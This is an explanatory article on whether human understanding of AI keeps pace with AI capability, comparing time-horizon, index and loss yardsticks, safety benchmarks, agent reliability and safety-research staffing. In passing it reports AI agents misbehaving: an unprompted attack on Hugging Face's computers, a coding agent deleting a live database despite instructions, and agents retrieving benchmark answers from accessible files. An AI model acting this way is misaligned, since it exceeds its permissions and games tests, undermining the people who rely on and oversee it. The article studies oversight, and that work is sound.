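# Measuring whether understanding of AI keeps pace with AI capability

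## The question and the yardsticks for AI capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude gain new abilities every few months. The people who build, test and use these systems also keep learning how they work, but their understanding may not keep pace with the new abilities. People offer opinions about this more often than they measure it.

One prominent answer comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Amodei judged that AI was further ahead than interpretability and moving very quickly. He said he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to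 ten years. But he worried that AI might not leave that much time, since systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's target date for interpretability that catches most problems was also 2027.

Seventeen months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. His second was that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei also addressed an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know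 what to do with the extra time. He thought this was fair in 2023, when studying models for signs of deception was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argued that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

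Testing whether understanding of AI keeps pace with AI capability means comparing how fast each grows, which requires a measure of both. Capability here means what an AI system can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. It has several well-developed yardsticks, but "understanding" needs to be clarified before anyone can measure it.

### How a system can work without anyone knowing how

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and uses multiplication and addition to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a program runs the network on real text and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. For each parameter, the program works out whether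 a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right token more probable, then moves the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers write this procedure but don't choose the final value of any parameter, so they can produce a model that predicts very well without ever learning what method it uses.

Amodei points out that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. By contrast, he says, a character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there, as in other ordinary software. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

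The developer can read every parameter, but individual parts of the network rarely stand for individual ideas. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons (their small computing units) by packing many concepts into the same neurons, so most neurons respond to an incoherent mixture. Researchers have still managed to explain some answers by tracing short chains of computation. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal pattern for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", and that pattern together with "capital" activates "Austin". Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such chains, but as of April 2025 researchers had found only a small number.

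### What "understanding" covers

Suppose a bank has a model rewrite its payment software. The bank would use interpretability to learn which internal computations led the model to choose one design over another. It would use evaluation, which means testing a model to establish its abilities and tendencies, to learn beforehand how often the model's code works and whether the model tends to fake a result when it gets stuck. Oversight means that people understand what the system is doing while it works and can correct it. Afterward, the bank's engineers still have to follow the work, which means reading the new software and understanding why it does what it does.

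A bank could have any one of these without the others. A driving examiner can pass a driver without knowing any neuroscience, and an evaluator can test a model without examining its internals. But testing from outside is weak at showing whether a model deceives people, because its outward behaviour is what's in doubt. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. A supervisor may have a working stop button without knowing when to press it, and a computer can verify every step of a proof that no mathematician has followed.

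Two kinds of indicator can measure progress in each of these senses. Input indicators measure effort, such as the number of full-time researchers a company assigns to interpretability. Outcome indicators measure what the effort achieved. Amodei's essay gives an example of an outcome indicator. Researchers had found over 30 million "features", internal patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, in a mid-sized commercial model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the share found was about 3% at most. The billion is a guess, and a catalogue of concepts does not explain how a model combines them. But the share does measure a result, and a company could double its interpretability staff without raising it.

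The same distinction applies to capability, where the computing power that goes into training is an input. The three yardsticks below all measure outcomes.

### Time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take skilled humans before the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then gives a model tools, runs it six times on each task, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time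 horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

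When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. METR later marked readings above 16 hours on its original tasks as unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. The rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months, but this is only a rough check because the two readings come from different tasks.

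The measure is limited mostly by its choice of tasks, which are mainly self-contained software tasks with clear criteria that a program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

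The choice of 50% matters too, because many jobs need much higher reliability. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but it is less independent of the 50% horizon than it looks. METR (2026) explained in a note on the method's limits that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ordinary benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions, wear out. Within months or a few years models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them, a condition known as saturation, and a new benchmark gives no direct comparison with models that only took the old one. The research group Epoch AI gets round this by stitching benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method, which resembles the one that lets examiners compare pupils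 who sat different papers. For each pairing of a model and a benchmark they assume

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α reflects how closely bunched the benchmark's questions are in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. If capability is one unit higher and α is 1, it scores 73%; with α at 3, it scores 95%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took several benchmarks supply the links, so that a 2023 model and a 2025 model get positions on one scale even if they never answered the same question.

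The zero point and unit size of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* are arbitrary, and the published version sets them by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single score therefore means nothing alone, but differences between scores and rates of change are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so the two yardsticks rank models in largely the same order.

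Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe capability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that includes images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its field, and that developers can inflate their results by training towards particular benchmarks. The index also misses any ability that its benchmarks don't test.

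*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The evidence for an earlier speed-up, around the arrival of models that write out their reasoning before answering, depends somewhat on the metric. Epoch AI tested four metrics for it, and one, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

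### Pretraining loss

The third yardstick, pretraining loss, doesn't use tasks. Developers train a model in stages, and the first and most general is pretraining, the next-token prediction described above. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

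Companies used to keep these numbers private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a common yardstick for developers. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to the last of these models, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. That gain looks modest for such a difference in ability, which is why a newcomer can learn little from the raw loss.

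Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure needs some care because it describes one company and one small sample of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would by itself shift the scores. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the bend, which is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep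 line reflects catching up, and extending it forward would be misleading.

More importantly, loss omits everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is clearly more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

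Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the capability gains that loss misses, using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He found that among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%), though he doubts that the figure applies neatly to closed models like OpenAI's. Loss can also be manipulated once a limit depends on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss is infinite on text that includes the letter, and by that measure it looks incapable.

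So far the bend of early 2026 appears in loss but not in the broader scores. According to a METR research note of 5 December, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend, while Epoch's index and a second capability index, MCI, have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss scores a model one token at a time, whereas a benchmark usually lets it write at length before it answers, and a model can improve at one without improving equally at the other.

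## Why progress in capability and in understanding lacks a common unit

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon cover many of the same models, but their charts look very different. The index rises in a nearly straight line, which makes AI progress look steady. The time horizon stays close to zero for years and then shoots up, with the latest models far above all earlier ones, which makes progress look explosive.

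The difference lies mostly in the scales. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that turns one into the other:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Here C is the capability score in the original units, on which GPT-5 scored about 2.6. Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so C is roughly the logarithm of the horizon. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which by this formula makes the horizon 7.6 times as long each year. Over three years at that pace, C rises by 1.65 and the horizon grows 440-fold.

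### What the numbers on each scale mean

Some scales show which of two things has more of a quality, but not how much more. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10 because zero is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful too. Words like "accelerating" require equal steps, and "ten times better" also requires a true zero. Exam marks usually have neither. A pupil with six marks out of ten is probably better at maths than a pupil with four, but the marks don't show that the first is 50% better.

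Time horizon has a true zero and meaningful ratios, but only as a measure of hours of human work. Capability may not grow in proportion to those hours, and assuming that it does leads to odd results. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. In doublings of the horizon, the upgrade added 1.3, which is about five months of progress at the pace METR reported in November 2026.

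The steep curve in AI time horizons may reflect human task times as much as AI progress. As a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes them tends to grow exponentially. Most adults can multiply seven by eight in a second or two, but would need weeks of study to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If that pattern holds in general, a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have a time horizon that grows exponentially. Human task times also depend on who does the task. On tasks that came from maintaining METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired.

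Epoch's index avoids the explosion, but its steps are equal only by assumption. On its S-shaped curve, with α set to 1, rises from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each equal one unit. On a straight line, the last rise would be only about two-thirds of the others, because it is 15 percentage points rather than 23. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores about as well, so the data don't show which steps are equal. On their index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was also possibly twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. They suggest that the early data were too sparse, or that the many releases in between made the later jump seem smaller. The choice of curve could also explain the mismatch.

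Changes in a trend's slope have the same weakness. On both yardsticks, progress appears to speed up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But many new benchmarks appeared at the same time, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new models were strongest. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's original task set also changes partway up the scale, from very short software actions to longer projects. So the two yardsticks may agree partly because their tests share a flaw. The scores are also consistent with a real acceleration.

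Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the index closely predicts the time horizon, so models can be meaningfully ranked by capability even if it makes no sense to call one twice as capable as another. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon over time gives a fairly straight line, which is useful for forecasting future horizons but can't show whether capability scales with the hours or with their logarithm.

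Another reply is to give up on a single number. Capability has many dimensions, nearly every measure of it is rising, and the exact shape of the curve makes no difference to many decisions. A regulator who wants to test every model that can break into a bank only needs to know which models can. Even a perfect scale wouldn't identify such thresholds, just as measuring water's temperature doesn't by itself reveal that it boils at 100°C. But the shape does matter when asking whether understanding keeps pace with capability, because that means comparing two rates of progress.

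### A worked example

Understanding needs its own scale, and many of its outcome indicators are shares, such as the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain. METR's time horizon readings rose from one hour for March 2025 to 27 hours for November 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of behaviour researchers can explain rose from 25% to 50% over the same period.

The simplest "gap" is the horizon divided by the share. It rises from 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 to 27 ÷ 0.5 = 54, a 13.5-fold increase. One can also count doublings, in which case capability doubled 4.75 times and understanding once.

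The comparison changes when progress is measured in odds. When the share rose from 25% to 50%, its odds tripled, from one to three to one to one. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds that statisticians usually work with, rose by 1.10. For capability, odds apply to a model's chance of success on a particular task, not to the horizon itself. In the simplest version of METR's curve, those odds equal the horizon divided by the length of the task, so a 27-fold rise in the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by 27 and adds 3.30 to the log-odds. The gain in percentage points, however, depends on the task. The success rate rises from 25% to 90% on a three-hour task, and from 0.4% to 10% on a task of 243 hours, or about six working weeks.

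| Scale | Growth in capability | Growth in understanding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 27-fold | 2-fold | Gap 13.5 times as wide |
| Doublings | 4.75 | 1 | Capability gains 3.75 more |
| Log-odds | 3.30 | 1.10 | Capability gains 2.20 more |
| Percentage points, three-hour task | 65 | 25 | Capability gains 40 more |
| Percentage points, 243-hour task | 10 | 25 | Understanding gains 15 more |

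Suppose the horizon grows another 27-fold, to 729 hours, while the explained share rises from 50% to 96.4%. Measured in doublings, understanding again falls far behind, even though researchers have now explained nearly everything. The explained share has grown by only 0.95 doublings, slightly less than the one doubling last time. Measured in log-odds, understanding keeps pace exactly, because the odds also grow 27-fold, from 1:1 to 27:1.

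Comparing doublings is unfair to understanding when it is measured as the share explained, because a share can't exceed 100%, and a share of 25% can double only twice. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles twice in about seven months and can keep doubling. Understanding will therefore eventually appear to fall behind, even if researchers explain everything. Counting halvings of the unexplained share can create the opposite bias. That share can keep halving forever, so understanding could appear to outpace any capability score capped at 100%.

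### Measuring the delay in months

Dates offer a way round much of this. For a capability level c, let t_C(c) be the date when a model first reached it. Let t_U(c) be the date when people first met a stated standard of understanding for a model at that level. The lag is

L(c) = t_U(c) − t_C(c)

Suppose a model first reached some level of capability in January 2025 and researchers met the standard for understanding it in January 2026. For a higher level, the dates are January 2026 and July 2027. The lag has grown from 12 months to 18.

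If every capability score is replaced with its logarithm, or with any other function that keeps the models in the same order, each capability level gets a new number, but the same model is still the first to reach it, on the same date. The date when researchers met the standard for understanding doesn't change either, so the lag between the two dates stays the same. A chart that shows steady AI progress and one that shows explosive progress therefore give the same lag if they rank the models alike.

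The trend doesn't depend on the capability scale either, if we plot each lag against the date a model first reached that level. In the example, the lag grew by six months over a twelve-month period. A constant lag would mean understanding advances as fast as capability did, only later, and a shrinking lag would mean understanding is catching up.

Ho and colleagues use time in a similar way to compare companies. The ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier moved 0.55 units a year, which puts the companies roughly four months apart. Their conversion assumes the frontier moves at a steady rate, whereas calculating the lag requires only the two dates.

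Measuring the lag requires a fixed standard of understanding. "Researchers can explain half of what the model does" can serve as a standard only if someone specifies which behaviour counts, what qualifies as an explanation and who checks it. If researchers loosen the standard from one model to the next, the measured lag shrinks without any progress in understanding. Capability indexes also sometimes rank models differently, so the date when a model first reached a given level can depend on the index. Researchers may meet the standard on a later, smaller model that matches an older one's scores, which shows understanding at that capability level but not of the older model itself.

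Outsiders must also be able to date the model, but they usually know only its release date, and the company may have been using it for months by then. If companies start to hold models back for longer, lags counted from release will shrink even though researchers work no faster. Some standards will also remain unmet. If researchers still hadn't explained a January 2025 model in December 2026, the lag is at least 23 months, but its full length is unknown. Counting only the models that researchers have explained would make understanding look faster than it is.

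### Tests of safety that measure capability

A measured lag between capability and understanding can also mislead if the standard of understanding actually measures capability. Scores would then rise whenever models improved, so understanding would seem to keep pace whatever researchers did. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to detect this problem in safety benchmarks, and defined "safetywashing" as presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

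They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, reasoning and maths. After rescaling each benchmark to the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This single combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and a model's value on it is its capability score.

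They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. Because this step uses only ranks, stretching either of the final scales does not change the correlation.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, American pupils' maths results on the SAT and the ACT, two university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. In all their results, a higher safety score means a safer model.

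| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
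| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. QuALITY and GPQA matter most here because researchers had used them in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't fully judge. A company could train a larger model, score higher on both benchmarks and report better oversight, even though nobody had become better at supervising the model.

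The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of what to measure. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is often scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models, while a measure that isolates calibration error correlated at only 20.1%.

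Work on the affected benchmarks can still be useful despite these correlations. Testing two oversight methods on the same model holds capability constant, so a better score can reflect a better method. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, but they doubt that researchers and companies will stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They also stress that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good; a test that measured nothing would have one too.

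The figures should be read with some caution. They come from models of 2024 or earlier, which ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. Correlations also change between model generations. ANLI, a set of questions that its designers chose because they fooled the models of their day, may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency, the area that includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their method can test a future measure of explained behaviour, but we can't tell from their results how closely such a measure would track capability.

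### Reliability and accuracy in the same agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured capability alongside reliability, which is related to understanding, on the same AI agents and tasks. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The paper starts from the premise that a success rate doesn't show what people most need to foresee. A manager can give certain tasks to staff if an agent always fails on that kind of task, but not if it fails just as often at random. A success rate also counts a badly formatted answer the same as a failure like the one in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to make such changes.

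Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A consistent agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. A robust agent still works when tools break, data formats change or instructions are reworded. A predictable agent accurately estimates how likely it is to have succeeded, and a safe agent rarely breaks rules and does little harm when it does. Twelve metrics measure these dimensions. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare disasters.

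The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant work, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked each agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

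Over those 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, from the software company causaLens, gives yearly gains on GAIA of about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, but these figures come from the Princeton team's preprint, which the team has since corrected.

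One correction changed how consistency is scored. The preprint's formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed. The new formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so four successes out of five now score 0.36. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, for instance from a file in a folder they could access, and blocked the routes it found. The broad pattern held after both changes.

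Reliability is less separate from accuracy than it was designed to be. In Princeton University's table, ranking the 15 agents by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by reliability, with a correlation of about 88%, which is very high by the standard of Ren and colleagues. A likely reason is that the team scores predictability with the Brier score. Predictability correlates with accuracy at about 90%, compared with only about 58% for consistency. Predictability also accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference in reliability between the best agent and the worst. Part of that difference is real, since calibration measured on its own rises from 0.36 for the worst agent to 0.93 for the best. But some of the modest rise in reliability probably just reflects higher accuracy.

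The scale problem also arises here, even though both scores run from 0 to 1. Between the least and the most reliable agent, accuracy differs by 58 percentage points and reliability by 18, so accuracy seems to have improved three times as much. The two improvements are closer when measured by what remains to be fixed. The most reliable agent's failure rate is 3.3 times lower than the least reliable agent's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 2.4 times lower.

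In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report results that would reach 100% reliability in three years if extended in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If they are right, a steady pace on their chart would require faster and faster progress.

The finding most relevant to understanding is that agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they have failed. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GAIA, this ability hasn't noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it has got worse. A user may know that an agent fails one time in five without knowing which answers to check. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one way of building the agent for each,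 so it's unclear how widely this holds. It also covers only an agent's own warnings, and a person or a separate monitoring system might spot failures that the agent misses.

### Why the amount of understanding needed may rise

Even a perfect measure of understanding would not establish how much understanding people need, and that amount may change as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should have to be more reliable the more autonomously they act. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if it acted alone. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think unpredictable failures stop mattering only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%.

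Longer tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a company accepts a 10% chance that an agent makes a serious mistake during a task. If the task takes one hour, the hourly risk can be 10%. If it takes 27 hours, with the same risk in each, the hourly risk must fall to 0.39%, about 26 times lower. The company therefore needs much better evidence that the agent is reliable, even though its tolerance for risk is the same.

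More capable models can also do more damage. The strongly negative result for biosecurity in the table above means that more capable models contained more information that could help someone make a biological weapon. A mistaken belief about what a model will reveal may be harmless if the model is weak but could be disastrous if it is strong.

A lag measured against a fixed standard misses any rise in how much understanding safe use requires. In the worked example, the share of behaviour researchers could explain rose from 25% to 50%. If safe use required 30% at the start and 80% at the end, the shortfall grew from 5 percentage points to 30. For supervision, this kind of shortfall is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight people need and the oversight they achieve. Researchers can also measure lag against a rising standard if they specify in advance what each capability level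 requires. That lag would show whether understanding is sufficient, while the lag against a fixed standard shows how fast research is moving.

The requirement doesn't have to rise everywhere. Ren and colleagues expect some safety problems to disappear as models improve, while others grow or appear for the first time. People can also lower the requirement by giving an agent less freedom, for example by approving each payment first. That helps only if they can tell a good payment from a bad one, which gets harder as the work becomes more complicated.

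Other industries set such requirements before anyone uses the product. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial into regular use. A similar rule for understanding would set how much of a system's behaviour people must be able to explain or predict before the system may act alone. The figure would differ between an agent that books flights and one that runs a power station.

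## Money, people and computing power spent on safety research

Inputs to safety and capability research can mostly be measured in the same units. Spending on both is measured in dollars, for example, so one total can be divided by the other. It is harder to decide what to count in each total. "Safety research" usually means work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. This includes most research on interpretability, evaluation and oversight, but also training methods and policy work that may not improve people's understanding of AI.

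### Headcount

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) listed organisations working on AI safety and made an intuitive guess at each one's full-time equivalents (FTEs) after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and recent output. His technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 FTEs. His list for policy, governance and advocacy has about 500 FTEs. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

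Those two pairs of numbers imply that technical staff grew 26% a year and non-technical staff 71%, but the trend lines McAleese fitted to 2010–2025 give 21% and roughly 30%. To see why, we can add up the staff on his 2025 lists for every organisation that already existed in 2022.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, original estimate | 300 | 100 |
| 2022, recomputed from the 2025 lists | 386 | 294 |
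| 2025 | about 600 | about 500 |
| Yearly growth since the original estimate | 26% | 71% |
| Yearly growth since the recomputed figure | 16% | 18% |
| Yearly growth in McAleese's trend lines | 21% | about 30% |

The 2025 lists include many organisations that existed in 2022 but that the first count missed, so much of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff comes from finding people who were already there. The recomputed figures instead understate growth, because McAleese gives every organisation its 2025 staff from the year it opened. Google DeepMind, for instance, has 30 safety researchers in his data as far back as 2010. He agrees that this makes the early years too high. It also leaves out any hiring by existing organisations, so the totals rise only when new organisations open. The real growth rate for technical staff since 2022 is probably between 16% and 26%.

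Readers who commented on the post mostly objected that the count is too low. One was surprised to see only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese replied that he included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he judged their size partly from their research agendas. The count leaves out company staff who spend some of their time on safety and academics who do similar work without calling it AI safety. Readers also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. One research centre at Berkeley is listed with 10 people, though a member put the number at 18. Other errors make the count too high. A Cambridge institute is listed with 25 people, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

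Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always go up. If he keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years, the 2025 count is probably missing people too. The reader guessed that the true figure was 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

Only some of these researchers work directly on understanding AI. McAleese lists 122 FTEs at organisations he classes under interpretability and 100 at those under evaluation, together a little over a third of the active total. The split is crude because he gives each organisation only one label, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability and none of Google DeepMind's do.

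Counts for 2026 cover only small parts of the field. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. Extending McAleese's technical count at 16% to 26% a year would give about 700 to 760 FTEs in 2026, but nobody has checked this extrapolation against a new list. One reader of McAleese's post estimated that the number of capability researchers grows by 30% to 40% a year. If so, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of AI researchers even as their number rises.

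### Grants and donations

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that AI safety grantmakers direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expected the figure to pass $1 billion soon. Much of this money comes through Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expect to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026. They also advise dozens of other funders.

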